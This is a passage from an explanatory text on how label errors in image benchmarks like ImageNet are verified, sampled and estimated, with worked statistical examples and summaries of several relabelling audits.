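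These figures are very hard to reconcile with later ones. Volkov and colleagues found that 8.3% of the validation images had a wrong label and fitted another class. At that rate, 1,500 images would contain about 125 errors. Chance can't explain a count of five, because five errors in a sample of this size put the true rate below about 0.8% with high confidence. The organisers also built the two sets the same way, by collecting one pool of images and dividing it at random into validation and test sets.

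The checkers most likely applied a looser standard. Neither paper describes what they were shown. If they looked at each image next to its label and judged whether the label was right, they were answering the same question as the workers and would have made many of the same mistakes. A computer vision researcher who sees a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper" has little reason to doubt the label. The 99.7% is probably a fair estimate of how often a second person, asked in the same way, would accept the label.

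The sample of 80 synsets was also limited to ImageNet's mammals and vehicles. It included no tools, clothes or furniture, so it could not reveal mix-ups over everyday words like "nail".

### One label alone or several together

Tsipras and colleagues tested how informative a yes answer is about an image. For 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, they asked workers the original question about labels other than the official one.

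To find plausible alternative labels, the researchers ran ten image classifiers, some accurate and some poor, and collected the five best guesses of each. Together with the official label, this gave about 14 candidate labels per image. They then placed each image in a separate grid for each of its candidate labels, and nine workers judged every grid. As in the original task, each worker saw one class name, its definition, a Wikipedia link and 48 images.

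For nearly 40% of the images, workers chose another label at least as often as the official one, and for more than 70%, at least half as often. If a yes answer reliably identified the class, workers would usually have chosen the official label much more often than any other.

Some of these extra labels were correct, because a picture can contain several things. Tsipras and colleagues later counted 2,156 images with objects from more than one class. Even if all of these were among the 40%, nearly half of the cases would still need another explanation. Workers also accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, for pictures where they saw only one object.

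The 40% is not an error rate, because classifiers had picked the competing labels as plausible, and the official label may be right even when workers like another just as much. The official labels were also at a slight disadvantage, since an image that got into ImageNet through a lucky run of yes votes will tend to do worse when new people vote on it. Tsipras and colleagues tested for this by counting the votes of only five of the nine workers, which should have made the effect stronger, but the results hardly changed.

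The experiment does establish that a yes vote for the official label is weak evidence that a picture doesn't belong to a similar class. ImageNet's workers probably would have said yes to many of these pictures under a different name, so the search results effectively determined which name those pictures got.

In a second task, new workers saw an image and a short list of labels, usually the ones that workers in the first task had accepted most often. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. The task covered the 6,761 images for which another label was still plausible. It left out images whose official label had been accepted far more often than any other, and 150 whose official label nobody had accepted, which Tsipras and colleagues took to be clearly mislabelled.

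Workers now settled on far fewer labels for the main object. The rules account for part of the drop, since each person could give an object only one name and had fewer names to choose from. But nine people who couldn't tell the classes apart would still have chosen many different labels. They disagreed much less than the first task would suggest, so a large part of the confusion in that task came from its question.

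When workers chose from a list, their main label matched the official one on only about 80% of the images. Roughly a third of the mismatches were pictures with several objects, where most workers thought a different object was the main one. The rest must be some mixture of wrong official labels and mistakes by the workers, who still weren't experts, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The results for similar classes show most clearly what the search engine contributed. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes where workers regularly accepted both names for images of either class. Image classifiers still did well on some of these pairs, probably because the two searches had returned different kinds of picture. The labels were therefore consistent even though the workers had done little to make them so. On other pairs, the best classifiers scored below 40%, and none did much better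 than chance at telling the two classes apart. The searches had probably mixed up those classes, and the workers had not been able to separate them.

### What a majority vote removes

An invented example shows why asking more people doesn't solve this. Suppose a query returns 1,000 candidate images, 390 right and 610 wrong, for a precision of 39%. Each worker accepts 95% of the right images and 5% of the wrong ones, and the workers make their mistakes independently.

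One worker would accept about 371 right images and 31 wrong ones, so 7.6% of the finished class would be wrong. If three workers vote and each accepts an image with probability *p*, the chance that at least two accept it is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Requiring two votes raises acceptance of right images from 95% to 99.3% and cuts acceptance of wrong images from 5% to 0.7%, which lowers the finished class's error rate to 1.1%.

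Next, suppose everything stays the same except that 61 of the 610 wrong images show a second meaning of the class name, and each worker accepts these 80% of the time.

| Invented case | Checkers | Right images accepted | Second-meaning images accepted | Other wrong images accepted | Share of the class that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second meaning | One worker | 371 of 390 | – | 31 of 610 | 7.6% |
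| No second meaning | Majority of three | 387 of 390 | – | 4 of 610 | 1.1% |
| Second meaning | One worker | 371 of 390 | 49 of 61 | 27 of 549 | 17% |
| Second meaning | Majority of three | 387 of 390 | 55 of 61 | 4 of 549 | 13% |

The vote still removes nearly all the ordinary mistakes, but it accepts more of the second-meaning images than a single worker would, because most workers accept them. Adding workers barely changes the error rate, which is 13.0% with a majority vote among five workers, the rule Kinetics used, and 13.3% with nine. With enough workers, all 61 second-meaning images are accepted.

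A stricter threshold helps somewhat. If all three workers had to say yes, only 31 of the 61 images would get in and the error rate would fall to 8.6%, but the class would also lose 56 of its 390 right images. This works only because the invented workers accept the second meaning less often than the right one. If they accepted both equally often, no threshold could separate the two meanings, and the same limit applies to ImageNet's class-by-class thresholds.

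The 95% assumed here is generous, because real workers are less consistent. Recht and colleagues mixed images from the original validation set into their grids, and workers selected them only 71% of the time on average. Some of the gap comes from images with wrong labels, which even a perfect worker would reject.

Voting therefore removes independent slips but not shared misunderstandings, and the workers' agreement makes the labels that remain wrong look reliable.

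### How a definition gets lost

ImageNet's classes come with written definitions, which should prevent such misunderstandings, but a class's meaning could still be lost at several points between WordNet and the worker.

The project's team wrote in the slides for a talk, ImageNet (2010), that some workers "do not read or understand the definition", and gave "box" and "keyboard" as examples. One WordNet synset called "box" means a marked area on a ball field where the batter, the catcher or a coach stands. One called "keyboard" means a holder with hooks for hanging up keys. A worker who reads only the name will select cardboard boxes and computer keyboards, and so will most other workers.

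The team responded by adding a quiz on the definition, which tests workers' understanding before they vote. The 2009 paper mentions the Wikipedia link but no quiz, so workers may have checked the first three million or so images without one.

Workers can also reject correct images because they misread the class name. Those working for Recht and colleagues often took "nail", the metal fastener, to mean a fingernail, so they rejected many of the correct images in that class's original validation set. An auditor who relied on the low share of yes votes would wrongly conclude that these images were mislabeled.

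In other cases, the page itself didn't make the class clear. Tsipras and colleagues found that one swimwear class was called "maillot" and another "maillot, tank suit". The Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" also overlapped, so following them would not have helped a worker tell the classes apart.

Careful reading doesn't help if the definitions overlap. ImageNet has a class called "tusker", which WordNet defines as any mammal with prominent tusks, especially an elephant or a wild boar. It also has a class for the Indian elephant, whose definition mentions the male's tusks. A photograph of a male Indian elephant can fit both definitions, so a worker asked about either class should say yes. Recht and colleagues list this pair and two others ("projectile" and "missile", "screen" and "monitor"), and note that several more classes have unclear boundaries.

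Finally, a worker may understand the definition but lack the knowledge to apply it. Hardt and Recht count 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes. The task run by Tsipras and colleagues defined the Lhasa apso as a terrier with a long heavy coat, raised in Tibet as a watchdog. A photograph can show only the coat, and other breeds have long coats too.

### Expert reviewers, side-by-side classes and test items

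These failures need different remedies. A reviewer who knows the subject can supply missing knowledge, and one who knows the dataset can at least be relied on to read the definition. Recht and colleagues did the second kind of review. After the workers voted, the researchers checked every image chosen for their new test set, removed those that were wrong, unclear or nearly identical to others, and drew replacements. They repeated this for 33 rounds until the set stopped changing, though most rounds changed only a few images. Over those rounds, a standard image classifier's accuracy on the set rose by about four points, which suggests that the vote had let through a fair number of bad images.

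Their page showed the ten new images for a class next to ten from the original validation set. In one round, this revealed that about half of the new "great white shark" pictures were museum models or statues, while the original set had fewer of these. The comparison suited their aim of matching the old test set, but it is riskier in an audit, because the original images may include the errors the auditor is looking for. The reviewers were also machine learning researchers, who could recognise a fingernail but might not be able to tell terrier breeds apart.

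People who see classes side by side can tell which differences matter. Someone who sees both "tiger" and "tiger cat" is unlikely to label a tiger as a "tiger cat". But a list only helps if it includes the right answer. Tsipras and colleagues took their alternatives from ten classifiers trained on ImageNet, so any class that none of the classifiers suggested was missing from the choices.

Test items are images with a known answer, hidden among the others to find out which workers are paying attention. Tsipras and colleagues put at least five in every grid, all of them validation images that officially belonged to the class. They discarded any grid where the worker had selected fewer than 40% of these, along with all the work of ten people who did especially badly. This removed 3,617 of 35,406 completed grids, about 10%.

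Such a test catches workers who select too few images, but someone who selected all 48 would pass it. Query errors get into a dataset when workers accept too many images. Recht and colleagues used a better mixture, with at least three images from the class and three from a closely related one.

Both teams took their test items from ImageNet, so a wrong official label could make the answer key wrong. If one of the test items for "tiger cat" was a tiger, a worker who correctly left it out lost marks. To detect a misunderstanding that workers share, an auditor has to guess what it might be and add an example by hand. Putting a few photos of fingernails in the grid for "nail", with "no" as the correct answer, would show how many workers thought the word meant fingernails.

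## Drawing an audit sample and estimating the error rate

An auditor has to look at the items again to find out how many wrong labels the checkers missed. Few auditors have the resources to review a whole benchmark, so most review a sample and estimate the error rate from it.

### A random sample and its interval

Suppose an auditor draws 400 images from a benchmark of 50,000, giving every image the same chance of selection, and finds 24 wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 24/400, or 6%. Another 400 images would probably give a slightly different figure, so the auditor should also report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate for about 95% of samples.

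A good choice for error rates is the Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, writes out in full. If *p* is the share of wrong labels in the sample, *n* is the number of items reviewed and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 24 wrong labels in 400, this gives 4.1% to 8.8%.

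Most textbooks teach a simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 3.7% to 8.3% here. The difference is small, but the simple formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If an auditor finds no wrong labels in 100 images, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the benchmark is certain to have no label errors. The Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that a larger sample doesn't always make the simple formula more accurate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the formula's 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because, with 592 items, a sample with exactly one error gives an interval that ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of samples have exactly one error.

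In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) prefer an exact interval, which is slightly wider than necessary. Its common form gives 3.9% to 8.8% for the example. They also recommend a version that accounts for the size of the dataset, which matters if the auditor reviews more than about a tenth of the data.

When the sample is a small fraction of the benchmark, the benchmark's size hardly affects how many labels an auditor needs to review. If about 6% of labels are wrong, estimating the error rate to within two percentage points takes roughly 540 reviews, and to within one point roughly 2,170, whether the benchmark has 50,000 items or five million. Klie and colleagues found that few projects reported an error rate. Those that did gave a single number without a confidence interval, and those that checked only a sample didn't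 justify its size.

For an auditor who only needs to decide whether a dataset is good enough, Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. It doesn't estimate the error rate, but in their comparisons it needed up to 50% fewer reviews than estimating the rate did. For example, the auditor could review 260 items and accept the dataset if no more than nine are wrong. A dataset with 2% wrong labels would pass about 96% of the time, and one with 6% would pass about 5% of the time.

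All these formulas assume that the reviewed items are independent. Ten clips cut from one video probably share the same mistake, so the auditor learns less from them than from ten clips cut from different videos.

### Errors concentrated in a few classes

A random sample can estimate the overall error rate well and still fail to show where the errors are. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 classes of 50 images each. In 20 of the classes, half the labels are wrong because the search query had a second meaning, and the other classes have no label errors. The benchmark then has 500 wrong labels, an error rate of 1%.

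A random sample of 400 images will contain only about eight from the 20 bad classes, and about four of those eight will have wrong labels. About 13 of the bad classes won't appear in the sample, and only one or so will appear more than once. The auditor would correctly report an error rate of around 1%, but would see only a handful of mistakes that looked unrelated, with nothing to suggest that half the labels in each bad class were wrong.

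Reviewing whole classes makes the pattern visible, but a small number of classes gives a poor estimate of the overall rate. If the auditor used the same 400 reviews to check every image in eight randomly chosen classes, there would be an 85% chance of choosing no bad class and finding no errors. If one of the eight were bad, the estimate would be about 6%. When errors come from the query, images from the same class are not independent, so 400 images from eight classes give a much less precise estimate than 400 images drawn independently.

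A better plan is to take a few images from every class. With five from each, the auditor reviews 5,000 images and has about a 97% chance of finding at least one error in a class where half the labels are wrong. For a class with only five wrong labels in 50, the chance falls to 42%. A single error is not enough to reject a class, but the auditor can use it to choose which classes to check further.

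### Sampling by suspected risk

In stratified sampling, an auditor divides the dataset into groups, called strata, and samples separately from each one. The strata can be classes, but an auditor can also group images by how likely their labels are to be wrong, for instance by whether an automated detector flagged them, and review more of the suspicious ones.

The auditor then needs to weight the results, because the sample no longer resembles the benchmark. Each reviewed item gets a weight equal to the number of items in its stratum divided by the number reviewed there. In an invented example, a detector flags 5,000 of 50,000 images, and the auditor reviews 200 flagged and 200 unflagged images, chosen at random.

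| Stratum | Images | Reviewed | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 200 | 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Not flagged | 45,000 | 200 | 4 | 225 | 900 |
| Total | 50,000 | 400 | 104 | – | 3,400 |

The unweighted error rate is 104 out of 400, or 26%. The weighted rate is 3,400 out of 50,000, or 6.8%. By the same numbers, the detector flagged an estimated 2,500 of the 3,400 wrong labels, a recall of about 74%.

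*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the Wilson formula to samples like this by replacing *n* with an effective sample size, the number of simple random draws that would be equally precise. Here the 400 reviews are equivalent to about 690 simple random draws, which gives an interval of 5.2% to 8.9%. The interval is somewhat unreliable because it depends heavily on the four errors found among the unflagged images, each of which adds 0.45 percentage points to the overall estimate. The auditor would have done better to use about 285 of the 400 reviews on unflagged images, even though most of those reviews would find no errors.

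The estimate is valid even if the detector is inaccurate, because the auditor samples at random within each stratum and weights the results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about strata based on an AI model's stated confidence in its answers. Confidence scores that are too high or too low can still make the estimate more precise if they separate groups with different error rates. If they don't, the auditor gains little precision, but the estimate is still unbiased.

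*Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an audit that used these weights to check an AI system's labels on 19,405 research papers. A person reviewed 1,000 of the papers without seeing the AI's labels. Hiding the labels is a sensible precaution in any audit, because a reviewer who sees the existing label may just agree with it.

### Why flagged items are not enough

Reviewing only flagged items gives a lower bound on the error rate because it leaves out the errors the detector missed. The 6% that Northcutt and colleagues reported for ImageNet is a bound of this kind. In the example, the bound would be 5%, compared with the weighted estimate of 6.8%.

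In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in a dataset of 12,726 product descriptions. Each automatically generated label stated whether the text supported a claim about the product, such as its colour. Seven AI models, each given three prompts, judged every label. An expert reviewed the 1,416 cases where the majority disagreed with the existing label and found 946 errors. If all the other labels had been right, 92.6% of the dataset would have been correct.

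The researchers then had an expert check 400 of the remaining 11,310 labels, and 12 were wrong. All 12 came from cases where the AI judges had disagreed. The sample contained a disproportionate number of those cases, so weighting lowered the estimated error rate from 3% to 2.37%. That amounts to about 270 more wrong labels, which reduced the estimated accuracy to 90.5%. More than a fifth of all the estimated errors were in labels that the judges had passed.

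### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the auditor is always right. Real reviewers miss wrong labels, especially when two classes look alike, and sometimes reject correct ones. Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and many use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

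The correction uses two properties of the reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer marks as wrong. Specificity is the share of correct labels that the reviewer accepts. The labels marked as wrong are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

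Suppose the reviewer who found 6% of labels wrong has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. The corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.05/0.59, or about 8.5%. In a sample of 400, that means about 34 labels were wrong. The reviewer marked 24 labels as wrong, of which about 20 were wrong and four were correct.

The correction also widens the interval. Applying it to both ends changes the interval from 4.1%–8.8% to 5.2%–13.2%. This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity exactly, but Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that these figures are estimates too. If the auditor measured them on 50 wrong labels and 200 correct ones, including their uncertainty would raise the standard error of the corrected rate from 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points.

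Specificity needs especially careful measurement when errors are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. Edwards and colleagues give an example from HIV testing where 5.3% of 225 pregnant people tested positive. In a separate study of the test, one of 32 people without HIV had tested positive, which gives a specificity of 0.969. With this figure and a sensitivity of 0.941, the corrected rate is 2.4%, less than half the observed rate. The reduction comes entirely from that one false positive, and the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the rate.

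The formula can give a negative rate. If the reviewer with a specificity of 0.99 had marked only 0.8% of labels as wrong, the corrected rate would be −0.3%. This may be due to chance in a small sample, or the reviewer's error rates may not apply to these images.

### Error rates from different images

A reviewer's sensitivity depends on the kind of error. Almost anyone can spot a table napkin in a class of nappies, but few people can tell a sidewinder from a Saharan horned viper. If the auditor measures sensitivity on obvious mistakes and gets 0.95, the correction turns an observed error rate of 6% into 5.3%. If the benchmark's real errors are mostly confusions between similar species, and the reviewer catches only 30% of those, the true rate is about 17%. The auditor could not tell from the audit results which sensitivity was right.

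*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when an AI model labels posts on an online platform, error rates from a readily available test set will give the wrong correction if the model makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen posts. It proposes measuring the errors on a random subsample of the audit itself, using the same sampling weights. In an image audit, specialists could recheck some labels that the first reviewer accepted and some that the reviewer rejected, because rechecking only the rejected ones would reveal false alarms but no missed errors.

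The specialists also have to be better than the first reviewer, because a recheck can't reveal a misunderstanding that both share.

### A video corpus that tested its reviewers

In *The YLI-MED Corpus* (2015), Bernd, Borth and colleagues made a correction of this kind for a collection of Flickr videos. The corpus has 1,823 videos of ten kinds of event, such as weddings and parades, and about 48,600 videos that are supposed to show none of them. To build the second group, the team drew about 50,000 videos at random from a larger collection and removed any whose title, description or tags contained words like "birthday" or "wedding". Many Flickr videos have no useful text, so some weddings and birthdays were bound to remain.

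The team drew 500 of these videos at random for review, and 498 were still viewable. The reviewers found seven (1.4%) that showed one of the ten events. Only one person watched each video, so the team had also slipped in some videos known to show the events. The reviewers missed 10% of these. When asked about the misses, they described lapses of attention or record-keeping, not disagreements about what counted as an event.

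Dividing 1.4% by 0.9 gives the adjusted figure of up to 1.6%. This is the earlier correction with specificity set to 1, which is reasonable because the team treated all seven finds as real.

Bernd and colleagues advised users to assume an error margin of up to 2%, but that looks too low. The Wilson interval for seven out of 498 is 0.7% to 2.9%, and adjusting for the missed videos raises it to between 0.8% and 3.2%. The adjusted central estimate implies about 750 hidden events among the 48,155 unreviewed videos, with a range of about 370 to 1,540. A detector would be marked wrong for each hidden event it correctly found.

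The 10% miss rate is also uncertain, because the team doesn't report how many known videos it added. If there were ten and the reviewers caught nine, the interval for their sensitivity would be 60% to 98%. The known videos may also have been easier to recognise than the hidden ones, which would make the true miss rate higher.

All seven hidden events belonged to the five categories most common on Flickr. The team had found enough examples of these without looking through all the search results, so more of them remained in the pool. Seven errors were enough to show this pattern because there were only ten categories. In a benchmark with 1,000 classes, seven errors would probably have come from seven different classes.

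### Stopping an audit early

The 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval applies to a sample size chosen in advance. It no longer holds if auditors recalculate the interval after every batch of reviews and stop as soon as it looks narrow enough, because each recalculation adds another chance that the interval misses the true error rate.

A confidence sequence lets the auditor stop reviewing at any point and still have a valid interval for the error rate. It is a series of intervals, one after each review, and with a stated probability every one of them contains the true rate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) combined such a sequence with a method for choosing which items to review.

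The confidence intervals come from imaginary bets on the review results. For each possible error rate, say 10%, the method makes two series of bets, each starting with a stake of 1. One series bets that the true rate is higher than 10%, and the other that it is lower. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the bets are fair and neither stake grows on average. The chance that a given stake ever reaches about 44 is then at most 2.25%, however long the audit runs. If either stake reaches that level, the method rules out 10%. The rates it hasn't ruled out form the interval, and because each rate is tested with two series of bets, the overall confidence is 95.5%.

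To choose items for review, Lin and colleagues divided each dataset into strata by its existing labels, sometimes with extra information. They used 964 ImageNet classes as strata. For CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from several annotators, they combined the ten classes with four patterns of annotator agreement to make 40 strata. After each review, the method updates its predicted error rate for every stratum. It then samples more from large strata where the outcome is hard to predict, but makes 30% of its choices at random. As in any stratified sample, weights correct for the uneven selection.

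The researchers tested the method on datasets that already had corrected labels, revealing each correction only when the method "reviewed" that item. The table gives the number of reviews needed to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. For the three confidence sequences, the number given is the median of 100 runs.

| Dataset | New method, prioritised | New method, random order | Older confidence sequence | Fixed sample, textbook formula |
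|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera records, Kenya | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
| ImageNet validation images | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
| News text with tagged names | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

Choosing items strategically reduced the number of reviews by 26% on the Kenyan data and 19% on CIFAR-10N, but only 9% on ImageNet and 4% on the news text. The reduction on ImageNet was probably small because the dataset has so many classes. With 1,394 reviews spread over 964 strata, only one or two images are reviewed per class, which is hardly enough to identify the classes with many label errors.

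On ImageNet, the method also needed nearly twice as many reviews as a fixed sample. The comparison favors the fixed sample because its size was calculated from the true error rate, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Even so, an auditor who roughly knows the rate and is willing to choose the sample size in advance may not need a confidence sequence.

The gains were much larger when the target score depended on particular classes. For an accuracy measure covering 351 classes of man-made objects in ImageNet, the method needed 2,250 reviews, compared with 7,638 in random order.

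Poor predictions make the audit slower but don't invalidate the interval. When Lin and colleagues made the predictions for the Kenyan data far too confident, prioritising took 43% more reviews than random order. Reversing the ranking of strata for only the first 25 reviews eliminated the saving.

The guarantee assumes that the expert's answers are correct. If the expert missed 40% of the wrong labels, the method would still stop once the interval was narrow enough, but the interval would be centred on a rate that was much too low.

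## Relabelling ImageNet by hand: procedures and findings

Since 2020, several teams have relabelled some or all of ImageNet-1k's 50,000 validation images by hand. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a picture, so most teams first had to shorten the list to a few classes for each image. How they shortened the list affected which errors they could find.

### Judging the guesses of image classifiers

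Existing image classifiers can supply a short list of candidate labels for each image. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran 72 classifiers on 20,000 ImageNet validation images and 20,683 images from ImageNetV2, the new test set that Recht and colleagues built by copying ImageNet's procedure. They collected every distinct top prediction for each image, which gave 182,597 labels to check, or between four and five per image on average. Over three months, three of the researchers marked each label as correct or incorrect.

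The annotators accepted a class as correct if it appeared anywhere in the picture. One photograph labelled "picket fence" shows a wedding couple in front of the fence, so "groom" and "gown" are also correct. The annotators accepted both classes if one was a synonym or subset of the other, or if nobody could tell which was right, as with a shore that might belong to a lake or a sea. Under these rules, 18.2% of the validation images had more than one correct label, and those images had an average of 2.3.

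About a year later, five labellers, including the original three, each classified 2,000 of the images, choosing from all 1,000 classes. They had trained on other validation images and written a 400-page guide with entries for 431 classes. They had also consulted a dog-show judge about the hardest of the 118 dog breeds. The team then reviewed the labels of these 2,000 images again. It added labels to 531 images, modified the labels of 239 and left 1,320 unchanged.

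About a third of the labels changed, even though three people had checked every classifier prediction. The team attributes the changes to its better knowledge of similar classes. Many of the added labels presumably came from labellers naming something that none of the 72 classifiers had predicted. The other 38,683 images did not get this second review, so their labels probably have similar gaps.

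Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used paid raters to cover the whole validation set. Their labels are known as ReaL, for "reassessed labels". To choose the classifiers that would suggest labels, the team had five computer vision experts label 256 images, then searched for a small group of classifiers whose suggestions included at least 97% of the experts' labels. Six classifiers were enough, and they suggested an average of 7.4 labels per image.

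The procedure had three steps:

1. If all six classifiers agreed with the original label, the team kept it without showing the image to anyone. This left 24,889 images to review.
2. Five raters looked at each remaining image with up to eight suggested labels. For each label they answered yes if they were 95% sure it was present, no if they were 95% sure it was absent, and maybe otherwise.
3. A statistical method estimated how often each rater made mistakes and combined the five answers accordingly. For animals, the team added the original label as the vote of an imaginary sixth rater, because it thought the original labels drew on expert websites.

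The relabelling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team excluded the other 3,163 images, which ended up with no label. The original label remained for 90% of the labelled images.

Raters who saw the labels together found errors that the original yes-or-no question had not revealed. They changed one picture's label from "quill" to "feather boa", another's from "passenger car" to "school bus" and a third's from "purse" to "wallet".

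The first step is the weak point because the six classifiers had all learned from ImageNet's training images, which came from the same kind of search as the validation images. If a class contains the wrong thing in both sets, the classifiers can all agree with the wrong label, and half of the validation set passed because they agreed with the original labels. The sixth vote also favours the original label for animals, and ecologists later found that some animal classes are almost entirely wrong.

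*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed far fewer images in more depth. It examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one of the best classifiers of the time made on the 20,000 validation images Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. Each of the five panel members saw the image, the classifier's answer, the accepted labels and the labels that earlier reviewers had rejected. They also had the 400-page guide and could browse every validation image of a class.

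No earlier classifier had given 221 of the 676 answers, so nobody had judged those 221. All five members judged each one and discussed every disagreement. According to the team, a single member quite often noticed something that changed the outcome. In one case the classifier had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up taxis in that city, and found the same car model and number plate design.

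The panel reviewed all 676 cases and concluded that 298 (44%) were not clear mistakes by the classifier, because either its answer was acceptable or the existing label was wrong or doubtful. The paper's title comes from an image labelled "dough" that shows an unbaked bagel. Another image, labelled "bee", shows a bee-fly, which is a fly.

This percentage applies only to the apparent mistakes of a very accurate classifier, where label problems are bound to be common, so it is not an error rate for ImageNet. Vasudevan and colleagues also acknowledge that they never reviewed mislabelled images when all the classifiers repeated the wrong label.

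### What ecologists found in the animal classes

Wild animals make up 269 of the 1,000 classes. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 people with at least graduate-level education in the relevant field to check all 13,450 validation images in these classes. The experts saw each image with its label and said whether the label matched the animal, with "maybe" as a third option. ImageNet's original workers answered much the same question, but the experts were better able to distinguish similar animals, such as millipedes and centipedes.

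One to three experts judged each image independently. The majority decided, and a tie counted in favour of the label. Where there were two experts, as for fish and most mammals, a label counted as wrong only if both rejected it, which makes the results somewhat conservative.

Of the images, 12.3% were mislabelled. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes at least half of the images were mislabelled, and in five classes at least 90% were. Classes that name a single species had an error rate of 15.5%, compared with 9.2% for broader classes such as "scorpion".

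| Class | Images wrong | What many of the wrong images show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets, photographed indoors |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch | 90% | American goldfinches, a different species from the one in the class |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves, including ladybirds |
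| Crane (the bird) | 22% | Herons and egrets |

Most of these errors seem to come from the search term. "Kit" is also the word for a young fox, and a search for "leaf beetle" can easily return a beetle on a leaf. The black-footed ferret is rare and nocturnal, so there are few pictures of it, and its class name in ImageNet also includes plain "ferret". The original workers then accepted the search results. Luccioni and Rolnick point out that the photographers may have misnamed some animals before any worker saw the images.

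Experts can disagree too. For their 2024 analysis of ImageNet, Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel the validation images of four related classes. The expert found the right animal in 44% of the "weasel" images, 68% of "mink", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret". The last figure matches the ecologists' result. But "polecat" is not among the ecologists' ten worst classes, each of which had at least 60% of its images wrong, even though the expert left 68% of the "polecat" images unconfirmed.

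The difference probably comes from the rules for judging images. About 40% of the "polecat" images show domestic ferrets, which descend from the European polecat and interbreed with it. Even specialists find the two hard to tell apart. Such an image counted as correct if either of two ecologists accepted it. The single expert could also call an image ambiguous, and did so for 30% of the mink images, usually because the animal was too far away or partly hidden.

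### Comparing the audits with each other

By 2024, four teams had published new labels for validation images (Shankar et al., Beyer et al., Tsipras et al. and Northcutt et al.). Kisel et al. compared these labels and found that 57.2% of the images had been reviewed by more than one team, and that the teams often disagreed.

The 33% agreement that people quote from this comparison is easy to misread because it is a share of the entire validation set, not just of the images that several teams had reviewed. Several teams had reviewed about 28,600 images and gave identical labels to about 16,500 of them, so they agreed on about 58% of the images where they could have disagreed.

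The teams judged the original label correct for nearly 94% of the images whose labels they agreed on. The remaining 6%, about 1,000 images, includes ambiguous pictures and pictures with several classes as well as agreed corrections. So all the reviewing teams agreed that the label was wrong for at most about 2% of the validation set, far below the error rates that most of the teams' data imply.

The comparison may overstate how much the teams disagree. It counts two teams as disagreeing if both accept "desk" but only one also lists "monitor". Kisel and colleagues counted a decision in the labels from Northcutt and colleagues only if all five workers agreed, whereas the original study required only three. But Kisel and colleagues think the teams also disagree for a deeper reason, since each interpreted unclear class definitions in its own way.

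Duplicate images provide a different kind of evidence of label errors, because nobody has to judge what they show. Exact copies of 797 validation images appear in the training set, and Vasudevan and colleagues noticed that every copy has a different label from its validation image. Kisel and colleagues found another 29 pairs of duplicates with different labels within the validation set. ImageNet's builders seem to have removed copies only within each class. In some pairs, both labels may be correct, because the image shows two objects or the labels mean the same thing. In the others, at least one label must be wrong.

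### How the ReImageNet team worked

ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026, is the most thorough relabelling so far and covers all 50,000 validation images. The team had already analysed ImageNet's faults and expected the work to be fairly straightforward. They report that they were wrong to assume either that they could write good rules in advance or that trained annotators would then apply them.

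Seven annotators took part, though not all at the same time, and one lead annotator stayed for the whole project. They were between 16 and 50 years old, with education from high school to university. None was a specialist across the full range of classes, but some knew about dogs, cars or geology, and the team tried to give them matching classes.

Kisel and colleagues had listed 151 classes that overlap, form part of one another, mean nearly the same thing or usually appear together. New annotators began their training by studying these relationships, then practised on classes chosen for their difficulty, such as "reflex camera", which does not cover every camera. The researchers checked the practice work and gave feedback and more practice to anyone who fell short.

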